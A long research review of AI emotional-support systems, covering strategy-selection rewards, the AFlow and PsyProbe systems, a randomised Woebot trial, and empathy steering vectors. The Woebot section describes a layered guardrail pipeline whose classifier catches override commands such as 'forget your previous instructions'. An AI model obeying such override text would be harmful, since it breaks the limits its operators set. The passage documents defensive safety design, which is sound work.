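Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations*, trained the choice into the model that writes the reply, so no separate planner is needed. They suspected that a model falls back on familiar strategies where its knowledge is weak. After ordinary fine-tuning, their method continues as follows:

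1. The model answers the same conversation ten times, each time with a different example in its prompt. A program records the share c of answers that use the human supporter's strategy.
2. The program sorts the conversations. One is highly known if c is 1, unknown if c is 0, and weakly known in between.
3. It computes the entropy e of the ten choices, a measure of how spread out they are. Dividing e by its maximum, log 8 for eight strategies, gives a number between 0 and 1.
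4. Reinforcement learning trains the model to earn a reward, with a small penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version.

Leaving out that penalty, the reward is

r = c + 1 − e/log 8, if the conversation is highly or weakly known

r = c + e/log 8, if it is unknown

Suppose the right strategy is to ask a question. If the model asks a question in four of ten answers and reassures in the other six, c is 0.4, the scaled entropy is 0.32 and the reward is 1.08. Asking a question all ten times gives a reward of 2. If the model reassures all ten times, the conversation counts as unknown and the reward is 0. Splitting the answers evenly between two wrong strategies gives a reward of 0.33, which encourages the model to try alternatives until it finds the right one.

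The table gives the results on ESConv. Strategy F1 ranges from 0 to 100. For each strategy, it combines how often the model is right when it picks that strategy with the share of that strategy's uses that it identifies. These scores are then averaged over all strategies. The standard reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers in the right format.

| Model and training | Strategy F1 | Preference bias |
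|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 8.13 | 2.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 22.10 | 1.79 |
| The same, with standard reinforcement learning | 26.26 | 1.73 |
| The same, with the new reward instead | 26.16 | 1.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 7.59 | 2.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 21.79 | 1.30 |
| The same, with standard reinforcement learning | 22.69 | 1.27 |
| The same, with the new reward instead | 24.27 | 1.03 |

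The new reward cut Qwen's bias by about a third and left its F1 almost unchanged. For Llama, it reduced bias and raised F1. Three annotators compared replies produced with the new reward and with standard reinforcement learning on 50 conversations. For overall satisfaction, they preferred the new reward's replies in 41.3% of cases and the standard replies in 24.7%.

On ExTES, a set of ChatGPT-generated conversations with 16 strategies, prompted Qwen had a bias of 3.87, the highest value possible, which means it almost always preferred one strategy to the others. Fine-tuning lowered the bias to 1.06 and standard reinforcement learning to 0.65. The new reward lowered it only to 0.64, so most of the improvement on ExTES came from ordinary training. Zhou and colleagues did not compare their method with Kang's planner, which had reached a much lower bias on ESConv (0.36), with an F1 of 21.09.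 Their method therefore seems better at matching the human's choice, but not at spreading its choices evenly.

### Planning several turns ahead

Both remedies reward the model for matching what a human did at one point in a conversation. But a question may not help until three turns later, when the person's answer makes good advice possible. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFlow, a system that learns from such delayed effects in simulated conversations.

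One language model plays the help-seeker, a second plays the supporter, and a third scores each supportive reply for empathy, information, naturalness and how well the strategy worked. The program tries different strategies at each turn and builds a tree of possible conversations. After each new branch, it simulates up to three further turns and uses their average score to update the scores of the strategies that led there.

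AFlow then trains a policy to spread its choices in proportion to those later scores. In the ideal case, which the paper proves for a complete tree, the probability of strategy a in situation s is

π(a|s) = total reward reachable after a / total reward reachable from s

If the conversations that follow a question have a total reward of 3 and those that follow reassurance have a total of 1, the policy should ask a question 75% of the time. This proportional rule works against preference bias by keeping the weaker option in use, whereas a policy that always took the best-scoring branch would never reassure. In an actual conversation, AFlow again simulates a few turns ahead, uses the first strategy of the best path, and repeats the process when the user answers.

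A version of AFlow based on Qwen-2.5-7B reached a strategy F1 of 63.58 on ESConv, compared with 55.20 for GPT-4o and 59.50 for Claude 3.5, both now old models. Without the proportional rule, the score fell to 55.07. These scores can't be compared with Zhou's 26, because Zou and colleagues merged similar strategies and used different test conversations. Human experts preferred AFlow's replies to GPT-4o's in 48.5% of comparisons and GPT-4o's in 16.3%. But the training rewards came from one model scoring how a second model, which simulated a person in distress, had been treated. The results do not show whether planning ahead helps real people feel better.

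Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested *PsyProbe* with people who had real concerns. It is a Korean-language system for the early part of counselling, when the counsellor tries to understand the problem. It keeps a record with six headings: the problem, what made the person vulnerable to it, what triggered it, what keeps it going, what protects the person, and how it affects daily life. Each heading gets a gap score, which is higher if the information is missing, poorly supported or out of date. At every turn, a planner picks two kinds of response, such as a reflection and an open question, and another module proposes questions that would fill the largest gaps. A critic then keeps, adds, replaces or removes the question in the draft. All the modules are prompts to a general model, with no extra training.

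Each of 27 participants discussed the same concern in three sessions of up to 20 minutes, one with PsyProbe running on GPT-4o, one with a GPT model given a simple prompt, and one with a certified counsellor.

| Measure | Prompted GPT | PsyProbe | Counsellor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions | 0.263 | 0.815 | 0.830 |
| Understanding of the core issue (1–5) | 1.153 | 3.370 | not rated |
| Naturalness (1–5) | 2.87 | 3.72 | 4.19 |
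| Willingness to continue (0–2) | 0.33 | 1.19 | 1.59 |
| Empathy (1–5) | 3.77 | 3.84 | 4.52 |

PsyProbe asked questions about as often as the counsellor did, correcting the shortage of questions that Kang and colleagues had found in GPT-4. Participants were much more willing to continue, and some said the plain GPT model wrapped up the conversation too early. The score for understanding is less certain because the counsellor who ran the human sessions also rated the systems.

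The strategy planner may account for little of the improvement. When Park and colleagues removed it, the score for similarity to the counsellor's replies fell only from 0.5540 to 0.5525. Removing the record of the user's state lowered the score slightly more, to 0.5477, and removing the question and critic modules lowered it to 0.5470. These measures compare wording and general meaning, so they could easily fail to detect a better-timed question. Empathy hardly improved over the plain model. Park and colleagues suggest that the focus on questions may have left too little room for reflection, which human counsellors can use to keep a conversation going without asking questions.

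## Rules against a language model in a randomised trial of Woebot

Woebot was a self-help chatbot for low mood and anxiety. It used cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which people learn to spot distorted thoughts and replace them with more realistic ones. Its developer, Woebot Health, randomly assigned people to a rules-based or a generative version of the same program. Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*.

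The commercial Woebot followed a dialogue tree. Woebot Health defended this design in a 2023 article, explaining that its writers wrote every line, its clinicians reviewed each one, and classifiers helped choose which branch to follow. The company worried that a generative model would invent facts or tell a vulnerable user that they were a bad person, as some chatbots had reportedly done.

### Two versions of one program

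The trial recruited 160 adults across the United States in October 2023. For two weeks, 81 of them used the generative version and 79 used the rules-based one, without being told which they had. None had used Woebot before, and the researchers excluded anyone with a suicide plan or a recent attempt. The trial's registry record, as copied by Syfrah (2023), shows that healthy volunteers could take part and the primary outcome was satisfaction. It lists 175 participants, 15 more than the paper reports.

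Both versions asked how the user felt and why. If the user felt bad, Woebot asked about the problem, summed it up and checked that the summary was right. It then started an exercise called Thought Challenger, in which the user wrote down negative thoughts, identified the distortions in them and worked out alternatives. If the user felt good, Woebot asked for three things they were grateful for.

The rules-based Woebot summed up a user's problem by choosing categories from a list. In an example from Woebot Health (2024), a user worries that their coworkers don't like them. Woebot replies that this sounds like stress or anxiety and a relationship problem, and asks, "Does that sound right?" The generative version could paraphrase what the user said. When one participant called the day stressful and said they were depressed, it replied that the stress seemed to have left them feeling down, and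 the participant answered "pretty much".

People had fixed the order of the stages in both versions, so the policy was largely hand-written. The language model changed the realisation and also helped interpret what users typed.

### How a message passed through the guardrails

The generative version ran mainly on text-davinci-003, the model that Chen and colleagues had prompted with support strategies. Participants never dealt with it directly. The developers surrounded it with guardrails, which are checks and instructions meant to keep a model's behaviour within set limits. If a participant had typed "I failed my driving test again and I feel useless", the message would have gone through these steps:

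1. A classifier looks for a clear intention to harm oneself or others, or a mention of having done so recently. If it finds either, the message never reaches the language model, and Woebot offers a list of helplines. The rules-based version had this classifier too.
2. A second classifier decides whether the message is on topic. The developers had fine-tuned it on labelled questions and answers from their own testing. It lets through typos and requests for help, but catches gibberish, unrelated questions and commands such as "forget your previous instructions". Woebot answers those by steering the user back to its question.
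3. The program places the message in a structured prompt with a short set of rules. The model must not diagnose, give medical advice, answer off-topic questions or use offensive language, even when repeating the user's words. If it can't answer, it should apologise and repeat its request.
4. Filters from Microsoft, which hosted the model, check both the prompt and the reply for harmful content such as hate, sexual violence and self-harm.
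5. The program checks that the reply has the required format and contains no word from a banned list. Only then does the user see it.

Gallagher and Srinivasan (2023) add in *AI at Woebot Health* that the company limited the number of turns. The rules in the prompt work only if the model follows them. The format and word checks work even when it doesn't, but they can catch only faults that a simple rule can describe.

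After the trial, two members of the study team reviewed each of the 2,207 generated replies, and the lead investigator settled disagreements. They found no medical advice, diagnosis, offensive language or answer to an off-topic question. With no failures in 2,207 replies, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/2,207 (the "rule of three" for a 95% upper limit), or 0.14%, which is about 1,400 failures per million replies.

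The reviewers found four undesirable replies that broke none of these rules. Three were in Spanish, to a user who had written something like "bien" and may not have spoken the language. Campellone and colleagues count these as passes in their results but call them a "guardrail break" when discussing limitations. The fourth was to a participant who had said only that they were hungover. Woebot replied that this can mean "having a good time and creating memories", which could be harmful to someone with a drinking problem.

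The most dangerous messages were also meant to bypass the model, so the review provides little evidence of how the model would have answered them. The trial did not establish which checks were necessary. Campellone and colleagues suggest removing the layers one at a time to find out.

*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar two-way filter in Limbic Care, another company's therapy app. The filter screens messages for signs of a crisis, adjusts the prompt and checks the reply. When a user asks for specific therapeutic information, the app retrieves vetted text instead of relying on the model's own answer.

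### What the trial found

The table gives averages per participant, except in the first and last rows. Bond is a questionnaire score for the user's relationship with the chatbot.

| Measure | Generative | Rules-based |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of the problem that users accepted | 286 of 292 (98%) | 178 of 258 (69%) |
| Satisfaction (8–32) | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| Bond after three days | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Bond at the end | 3.9 | 3.9 |
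| Days of use | 10 | 9 |
| Sessions | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| Conversational exchanges | 266.6 | 342.1 |
| More comfortable with AI in mental health | 62% | 66% |

The difference in accepted summaries is very unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for several summaries coming from the same person. Users, rather than the researchers, judged whether each summary was right. But a close paraphrase of someone's own words is easier to accept than a category from a list, which can be plainly wrong. The paper calls the measure "empathic listening and reflection", although nobody rated the replies for warmth.

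The trial also doesn't show whether the improvement required generated replies, because better understanding and freer wording were introduced together. It didn't test a version in which a language model interpreted the user's message and then directed them to a reply written by a person. In July 2023, Woebot Health said that this combination had given the best results in its own work.

Campellone and colleagues did not design the trial to detect differences between the two groups. Satisfaction had a standard deviation of about 6 points in each group. A rough calculation from these figures puts the generative version's effect on satisfaction between a 2.5-point decrease and a 1.5-point increase (95% range). A large improvement is therefore unlikely, but a modest difference in either direction is possible.

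It is also hard to tell why the generative group had fewer sessions and exchanges. Campellone and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that understands people sooner may be more efficient. However, the averages work out at about 25 exchanges per session for the generative version and 27 for the other, so most of the gap in exchanges came from people opening the app less often. They may have got what they needed sooner or been less interested.

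Woebot Health paid for the trial and employed all 15 authors, and its staff judged whether the guardrails had worked. The data are confidential, so outsiders can't easily check that judgement. The models are also long out of date. A newer one could hardly improve on the 98% acceptance rate for summaries, so it would have to raise satisfaction in some other way, perhaps by conversing more freely.

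### Why better summaries did not raise satisfaction

Discussing the results, Woebot Health noted that most people in both groups thought they had the generative version. According to the paper, 66% of the generative group guessed their version correctly, compared with 34% of the rules-based group. If everyone chose between the two versions, 66% of each group guessed "generative", so a person's guess gave no indication of which version they had used.

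The company offered several explanations. The language model may have changed too little of the conversation for people to notice. Checking a summary with the user may also seem empathetic even when the summary is wrong, because the user can correct it and stay in charge. And CBT exercises depend mainly on the user's own effort to examine their thoughts, which they can do even if Woebot interprets them imperfectly.

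A further reason may be that Thought Challenger was the only exercise for negative feelings in the trial version. Anyone who reported a bad mood went on to it, so a more accurate summary could not lead to a more suitable exercise. Woebot Health expected language models to help match techniques to people, and said that its next study would test this.

Satisfaction may also be the wrong measure. In *Artificial Intelligence for Mental Health?*, the psychologist Linda Michaels told the Institute for Public Accuracy that it was "a fairly meaningless metric" for the effectiveness of treatment. Woebot Health reported that symptoms fell in both groups with no difference between them, but the trial was too small to detect one. It also had no untreated group, so symptoms might have improved without either chatbot.

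Some users found the scripted Woebot impersonal. A journalist in Scientific American found that it responded in much the same way whatever the problem, and thought this would be inadequate in a real crisis. This weakness may not have mattered in the trial, which lasted only two weeks and included healthy volunteers.

Greater engagement would not necessarily have improved symptoms either. McFadyen and colleagues compared Limbic Care, a generative app, with a digital workbook that covered the same CBT course, in a six-week trial with 540 people who had symptoms of anxiety or depression. People opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and used it for 3.8 times as long, but symptoms fell by similar amounts in both groups. Limbic, which makes the app, ran the trial. Because the workbook was a static document, the trial did not test how the app would compare with a scripted chatbot.

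### A therapy app against ChatGPT

Both versions of Woebot led users through a fixed therapeutic program. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a structure helps when the chatbot generates its replies. Over three weeks, 44 people were to have nine sessions with ChatMind, a generative therapy app, and 60 were to have nine conversations with ChatGPT, mostly running on GPT-4o. Another 43 received nothing. No participants were in psychiatric treatment.

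ChatMind used prompts based on solution-focused therapy. It first asked about the problem and what the person expected, then guided them towards a solution or a small step they could take. People in the ChatGPT group had no set program and were told to talk about whatever was bothering them, as if to a therapy chatbot.

| Change compared with no treatment | ChatMind | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Depressive symptoms (PHQ-9, 0–27) | −2.67 | −2.47 |
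| Severity and impairment from depression (0–20) | −1.13 | −0.54 |
| Anxiety (0–21) | −1.98 | −1.41 |
| Well-being (0–25) | +0.64 | +1.02 |

Only the two reductions in depressive symptoms were statistically significant, and both were smaller than the roughly 3.3 points that Kuta and colleagues cite as the smallest clinically important change. ChatMind did not significantly outperform ChatGPT on any measure. On depressive symptoms, its estimated advantage was 0.19 points, with a 95% range from 2.59 points better to 2.20 points worse. Each end of that range is almost as large as the whole benefit over no treatment, so the trial did not show that ChatMind and ChatGPT were equally effective.

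In the ChatGPT group, 62% completed all nine sessions, compared with 39% in the ChatMind group. Kuta and colleagues suggest that ChatMind's structured format may have discouraged people, but its users also had to obtain a promotional code. Completion was also measured differently. The app recorded the sessions people started, while ChatGPT users confirmed each week that they had done theirs.

Many participants left before the final survey. The paper's text implies that 37% did, but a table gives 52%. Participants knew which chatbot they had and rated their own symptoms. The first author had worked for the company that owns ChatMind and had helped develop the app, although researchers outside the company analysed the data.

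### What became of Woebot

The trial did not lead Woebot Health to put generated replies in its public app. In October 2024, its *Woebot for Adults Informational Booklet* (2024) still described the conversations as the work of human writers. In April 2025, the company announced that it would retire the app on 30 June, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025).

Alison Darcy, the company's founder and a co-author of the trial, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requirements for marketing authorisation. *What happened to Woebot?* (Aguilar, 2025) reports that this had been a problem even before the company began working out how to add generative AI. Regulators were still discussing how to handle such products that November, when Orrick's *FDA’s Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots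 for Depression* (2025) described a public meeting about a hypothetical prescription chatbot.

*Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* (2026) attributes the closure partly to regulatory uncertainty and partly to a broader preference for generative systems. The Woebot trial gives little support to the second explanation, because participants were about as satisfied with the scripted version as with the generative one, though each tried only one. Wysa, another therapy chatbot that began with rules, now uses "Generative AI technology in a deterministic framework", a description quoted in the same paper. This is similar to the generative version of Woebot, which was only used in a trial.

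## Steering vectors for empathy, and how they compare with prompts

The generative Woebot received its instructions as text, which the model could fail to follow. A steering vector changes the model's activations without changing the prompt. This requires full access to the model, so all the experiments below use open-weight models. These have between 2 and 14 billion parameters, which makes them far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

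### From contrasting replies to a vector

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a list of numbers that the next layer reads and updates. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list. The standard recipe, contrastive activation addition, has four steps:

1. Collect replies that show the target behaviour and replies that lack it.
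2. Run the model on each reply and record the activation at one chosen layer, often at the last token.
3. Average the activations of each set and subtract, which gives v = mean(with the behaviour) − mean(without it).
4. While the model writes a new reply, add a multiple of v to its activation at that layer, so that h becomes h + αv.

The number α sets the strength of the steering. When α is 0, the model behaves as usual, and a negative α pushes it away from the target behaviour. The vector v stays the same for every reply, whereas PPLM, a method from 2019, computes a new shift for every word.

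Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two warm replies give (4, 1) and (2, 3), with a mean of (3, 2). Two cool replies give (1, 2) and (1, 0), with a mean of (1, 1). The steering vector is the difference between the means, v = (2, 1). A user writes "I failed my driving test again", and the model's activation just before it replies is h = (1, 2). If this is the last layer, the model scores each candidate word by the dot product of h and the word's vector, then turns the scores into probabilities. Let the word vectors be (1, 0) for "Sorry", (0, 1) for "Because" and (3, −3) for "Darling".

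| α | Activation | "Sorry" | "Because" | "Darling" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−1, 1) | 11.9% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| 0 | (1, 2) | 26.8% | 72.7% | 0.5% |
| 1 | (3, 3) | 48.8% | 48.8% | 2.4% |
| 2 | (5, 4) | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 6 | (13, 8) | 11.9% | 0.1% | 88.0% |

A moderate α changes the reply from an explanation to sympathy, but a large α produces "Darling", because each unit of α adds 3 to that word's score and only 2 to the score of "Sorry". Weighted decoding failed in the same way when its weight was too high. In a real model, the effect is less regular because further layers process the shifted activation before the model scores any words.

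### Steering the three parts of empathy

Ha and colleagues built a separate vector for each EPITOME component in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They derived each vector from 100 Reddit replies that showed the component and 100 that did not. They left out posts that mentioned suicide or self-harm, so the results do not cover the messages where a bad reply could do the most damage. The steered models answered 200 posts, and the EPITOME classifiers scored their replies from 0 to 2.

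The team tried steering at every fourth layer. With α = 1, steering at layer 15 (about halfway through the stack) or layer 19 raised the target score for every component in every model. At later layers the effect sometimes reversed, and at the last layer Mistral's score for emotional reactions fell from 1.03 to 0.01.

The table gives the results for layer 15. The last column shows how GPT-5 mini, judging with the same EPITOME instructions, scored the change in the same replies.

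| Component and model | Unsteered | Change, α = 1 | Change, α = 2 | Judge's change, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions, Llama | 0.860 | +0.080 | +0.065 | +0.175 |
| Emotional reactions, Qwen | 1.135 | +0.100 | +0.235 | +0.200 |
| Emotional reactions, Mistral | 1.030 | +0.120 | +0.155 | +0.315 |
| Interpretations, Llama | 0.460 | +0.320 | +1.080 | +0.065 |
| Interpretations, Qwen | 0.160 | +0.160 | +0.470 | −0.005 |
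| Interpretations, Mistral | 0.240 | +0.350 | +1.360 | +0.150 |
| Explorations, Llama | 0.150 | +0.570 | +0.930 | +0.325 |
| Explorations, Qwen | 0.320 | +0.120 | +0.350 | +0.235 |
| Explorations, Mistral | 0.020 | +0.050 | +0.680 | +0.185 |

Steering changed the classifier's scores least for warmth, the quality most people would call empathy, and most for interpretations. The judge's scores for interpretations hardly changed. They were already at least 1.75 out of 2 without steering, which left little room for a rise, but they didn't fall consistently with α = −1 either. The evidence for steering interpretations therefore comes mainly from the classifier. No human rated the replies. Steering raised one of Mistral's replies, to a post about lying on the grass, from 0 to 2 on interpretations, but most of the steered reply is general praise of nature, with little about what the writer felt.

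Stronger steering also made Llama worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity on Wikipedia articles (lower is better) was 8.04 without steering, at most 8.40 with α = 1, and as high as 10.13 with α = 2.

The components also interfered with one another. Steering towards explorations lowered both other components in all three models. In Llama, with α = 1, emotional reactions fell by 0.225. The vectors for explorations and interpretations pointed in partly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity between −0.45 and −0.53. One likely reason for the interference is that a question takes up space in the reply that would otherwise go to sympathy.

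The choice of example replies also contributed. If replies that ask questions tend to lack interpretations, a vector made by subtracting the means captures both differences. Ha and colleagues tested this in Llama by balancing each set of examples on the other two components. The cosine similarity between explorations and interpretations weakened from −0.41 to −0.14, and steering towards explorations reduced emotional reactions by 0.05 instead of 0.12. Balancing the examples before building such a vector is therefore worthwhile.

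A one-sentence prompt telling the models to reflect the person's situation, show understanding and ask one open question increased explorations much more than the vectors did. Explorations rose from 0.12 to 1.22 in Llama, from 0.04 to 1.70 in Qwen and from 0 to 1.51 in Mistral. The prompt was no more selective than the vectors, since it shortened the replies and lowered emotional reactions in Qwen and Mistral. Ha and colleagues treat these figures only as a rough guide to scale, partly because they tried just four simple prompts.

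### How personas change empathy

Telling a model who it is can change its empathy more than steering does. Compared with "You are a person", the prompt "You are a cynical person" lowered emotional reactions by 0.55 in Llama, 0.735 in Qwen and 0.385 in Mistral. Ha and colleagues checked whether such prompts work by moving activations along the three empathy vectors. For each persona they took the average shift d in the activations and split it into a part that combinations of the three vectors can produce, d_E, and a remainder. They then calculated

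share = ‖d_E‖² / ‖d‖²

If d had a length of 10 and d_E a length of 1.7, the share would be 1.7²/10², or 2.9%. The measured average was between 2.6% and 3.1%, depending on the model. Three random directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional space would capture about 0.07%, so the overlap is small but larger than chance.

A persona probably changes vocabulary, attitude and much else, and any of these can make a reply warmer or colder. The vectors capture only the average difference between two sets of Reddit replies. The remaining 97% of the shift has some structure, since five directions account for 27% to 30% of its variation, but Ha and colleagues have not identified what those directions represent. Some of the mismatch may also come from the measurements, since they built the vectors from each reply's last token but averaged the persona activations over the whole reply.

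Llama's replies scored 0.105 lower on emotional reactions when it wrote as "a black person" than when it wrote as "a person". Adding the steering vector for emotional reactions raised both scores but did not close the gap.

### Steering towards and away from empathy

*Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (Cadile, 2025) studied a different kind of empathy, the willingness to abandon a task to help someone. In one scenario, a model has to collect coins while somebody nearby is being harassed. With α = −10, Qwen2.5 7B noted the harassment but kept collecting coins. With α = +10, it intervened to help the victim.

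Cadile built the vectors from 35 pairs of texts written by Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4 Turbo, each pairing an empathic text with a task-focused one. The vectors distinguished the two kinds of text almost perfectly in all three models tested, but steering with them was much less reliable. Success rates ranged from 50% to 87.5% for Qwen and from 50% to 80% for Phi-3 mini, depending on the scenario and layer. In a scenario about suicide, both models scored 50% at every layer. A vector that detects a behaviour well may therefore be poor at producing it.

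Qwen and Phi-3 could be steered towards or away from empathy and almost always stayed coherent. The third model, Dolphin, is a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose developers removed its safety training. Steering it towards empathy worked in 83% to 100% of cases, but steering it away produced empty replies, fragments of code and the word "move" over and over.

Cadile suggests that safety training may keep a model coherent under steering, but leaves the cause open because the three models differ in too many ways to isolate it. The steering strength may also matter. Cadile scaled every vector to a length of 1, but the gap between empathic and task-focused texts along that vector was about 1 in Dolphin's layer 12 and about 12 in Qwen's layer 16. A strength of −10 was therefore about ten times the gap in Dolphin but less than the gap in Qwen. This could explain why only Dolphin became incoherent, but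 not why it did so in only one direction.

### Switching warmth from turn to turn

A conversation may call for more warmth in one reply and less in the next. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, tested this with a fictional texting partner who is sometimes warm and sometimes cold. They changed a single neuron in Qwen3.5-4B. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the activation, so changing one is a form of steering that selects a vector the model already contains.

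They first tried four neurons from a public catalogue. One, labelled "Partner", mostly made the model insert words such as "partner". They then wrote a guarded and an eager reply to each of eight messages. For example, the guarded reply to "Can we meet again soon?" was "Maybe next week", and the eager one proposed tomorrow. They looked for the neurons whose activity differed most between the two sets of replies, and chose neuron 7515 in layer 9.

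A schedule set the strength for each reply to +0.3 (cool), 0 or −0.3 (warm), where 0.3 means adding a vector 30% as long as a typical activation. The schedule determined when the tone should change, and the neuron was used only to produce that tone. In an early round with irregular schedules, the replies followed 34 of 57 planned switches, went the wrong way once and otherwise showed no change. With a randomly chosen neuron, they followed 18 and went the wrong way 9 times. In the final round, the replies followed 21, 19 and 18 of 24 switches according to three model judges, compared with 7, 9 and 8 for a random neuron.

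The neuron could make the character colder but hardly any warmer, because the character was already eager. On a scale of emotional distance from 1 to 5, the three judges gave cool turns averages of 3.38, 3.43 and 3.05. Warm turns averaged 1.55, 1.45 and 1.39, almost the same as the unsteered replies at 1.56, 1.65 and 1.52. In a blind comparison of single replies, a human reviewer rated many pairs about the same, but generally found the steered reply more distant when the two noticeably differed.

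Making the character colder also affected its other behaviour. When asked for 9 times 6, the unsteered character answered correctly in all three trials. At a steering strength of +0.3, it answered correctly only once, and in some trials it replied, "Who cares about math". Chawla and Dhiman did not compare the neuron with a prompt telling the character to be distant, which would have been the simplest alternative.

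### SteerEval's test of vectors and prompts

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, made that comparison for 72 target behaviours. Their benchmark, SteerEval, covers personality, sentiment and features of language, with each behaviour defined at one of three levels of detail:

- Level 1 sets a broad aim, such as expressing autonomy.
- Level 2 adds a manner, such as expressing autonomy through choices the speaker makes alone.
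- Level 3 demands exact wording, such as including "self-authored".

GPT-4.1 mini gives each reply three scores from 0 to 4. The concept score C measures how well the reply shows the behaviour, the instruction score I measures how well it answers the question, and the fluency score F measures the writing. SteerEval combines them with a harmonic mean:

H = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Suppose the aim is to express autonomy in a reply about the failed driving test. "You decide when to rebook, and nobody else gets a say" might score 4 for concept, 4 for fluency and 2 for instruction, because it doesn't explain what went wrong. Its harmonic mean is 3/(0.25 + 0.25 + 0.5) = 3. A clear explanation that barely hints at autonomy might score 1 for concept and 4 for each of the others, which gives 3/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2. An ordinary average would give that reply 3. If any score is 0, the harmonic mean is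 also 0, so good writing can't make up for a missing behaviour.

People also rated the concept in 432 replies, and their scores correlated at 0.87 with the judge's. The correlation was highest for exact wording, at 0.95, since it is easy to see whether a word is there.

The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B, averaged over the three domains. RePS trains a vector on pairs of good and bad answers instead of subtracting means.

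| Method | Broad aim | Manner | Exact wording | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 | 0.81 |
| Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 | 3.10 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| Mean-difference vector | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 | 1.98 |
| RePS vector | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 | 2.56 |

The simplest vector did as well as a prompt on broad aims. It almost never produced exact wording, and raising α didn't help. When the researchers tuned α on separate examples, the best value was 1, the lowest in their results, for 18 of the 24 exact-wording targets. A fixed vector pushes every token the same way, but including "self-authored" requires a strong push at one point and none afterwards.

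The tie on broad aims doesn't hold in every test. In Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the mean-difference vector scored slightly below a plain prompt. When the prompt included three examples, it scored 3.08 to the vector's 2.69 in Qwen and 3.33 to 2.68 in Llama. The vectors had 70 training examples for each target. Xu and colleagues also built a separate set of reasoning targets, such as drawing conclusions strictly from stated premises, which are closer to explanation than targets for personality or sentiment are. On the broad aims in that set, Gemma scored 2.04 with a mean-difference vector, 2.69 with RePS and 3.08 with a prompt.

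All these tests used single replies and one target at a time. They suggest a vector is a reasonable way to make a model generally warmer, but a poor way to make it paraphrase a particular worry or ask a particular question.

### Why vectors fail on some inputs

A steering vector can improve replies on average while making many of them worse. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured this in Llama 2 7B with 36 sets of two-choice questions, such as whether to take 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. To build a vector for short-sightedness, the researchers ran the model on each question twice, once with each answer filled in, and subtracted one activation from the other. They then averaged the differences over 250 questions.

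They then added the vector while the model answered new questions. Steering made the desired answer less likely about a third of the time, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

The individual differences that go into the average explain this. Suppose three questions about one behaviour give the differences (3, 1), (3, 0) and (3, −1). Their mean is (3, 0), which points almost the same way as each of them. For another behaviour, the differences are (3, 0), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2). Their mean is about (0.33, 0), and two of the three point partly against it. Adding this mean may help with questions like the first and do harm on questions like the other two. Across the 36 sets, Braun and colleagues found that the more closely the differences aligned with their mean, the larger the average effect and the fewer answers moved the wrong way.

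More data would not solve this. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a longer thesis on the same experiments, reports that about 150 examples are enough for a stable vector for most behaviours. Rewording the training prompts did not help either. Seven versions of the prompts produced vectors that worked about equally well but often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07. Braun concludes that a single direction is often too simple to represent a behaviour. That seems likely for empathy, since comforting a frightened person and congratulating a proud one have little wording in common.

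A developer can at least estimate in advance whether a vector will work. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, compared several warning signs in six newer models and 38 datasets. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (variance with the behaviour + variance without it)

In the earlier example with warm and cool replies, v = (2, 1) has a squared length of 5. The variances of the two numbers add up to 2 for the warm replies and 1 for the cool ones, so the ratio is 5/(2 + 1), or about 1.7. A high ratio means the two groups are far apart compared with the spread inside each. The ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how strongly the model's answers responded to α.

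Bhattarai and Alhanai also made artificial data in which they knew the behaviour's true direction. In that data, a high ratio usually meant that subtracting the means had found that direction. They stress that the link between the ratio and successful steering is only a correlation. Their tests, like Braun's, used multiple-choice questions, so they don't show whether free-form replies stay fluent when steered by a vector with a high ratio.

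### Vectors that imitate prompts

If a prompt already produces the behaviour, one could train a vector to copy what the prompt does inside the model. Heyman and Vandeputte do this in a way that also captures how unevenly a prompt affects different tokens. Their method has three steps:

1. The model writes replies under a prompt that requests the behaviour. A judge keeps the replies that show it and make sense.
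2. A program runs the model on each reply twice, with and without the request, and records the difference in activations at every token.
3. Training finds a vector z, and a rule for how strongly to apply it, that reproduce those differences as closely as possible.

The rule computes the strength from the current activation h, using a learned list of weights w and a learned number b:

h becomes h + α · max(0, h · w + b) · z

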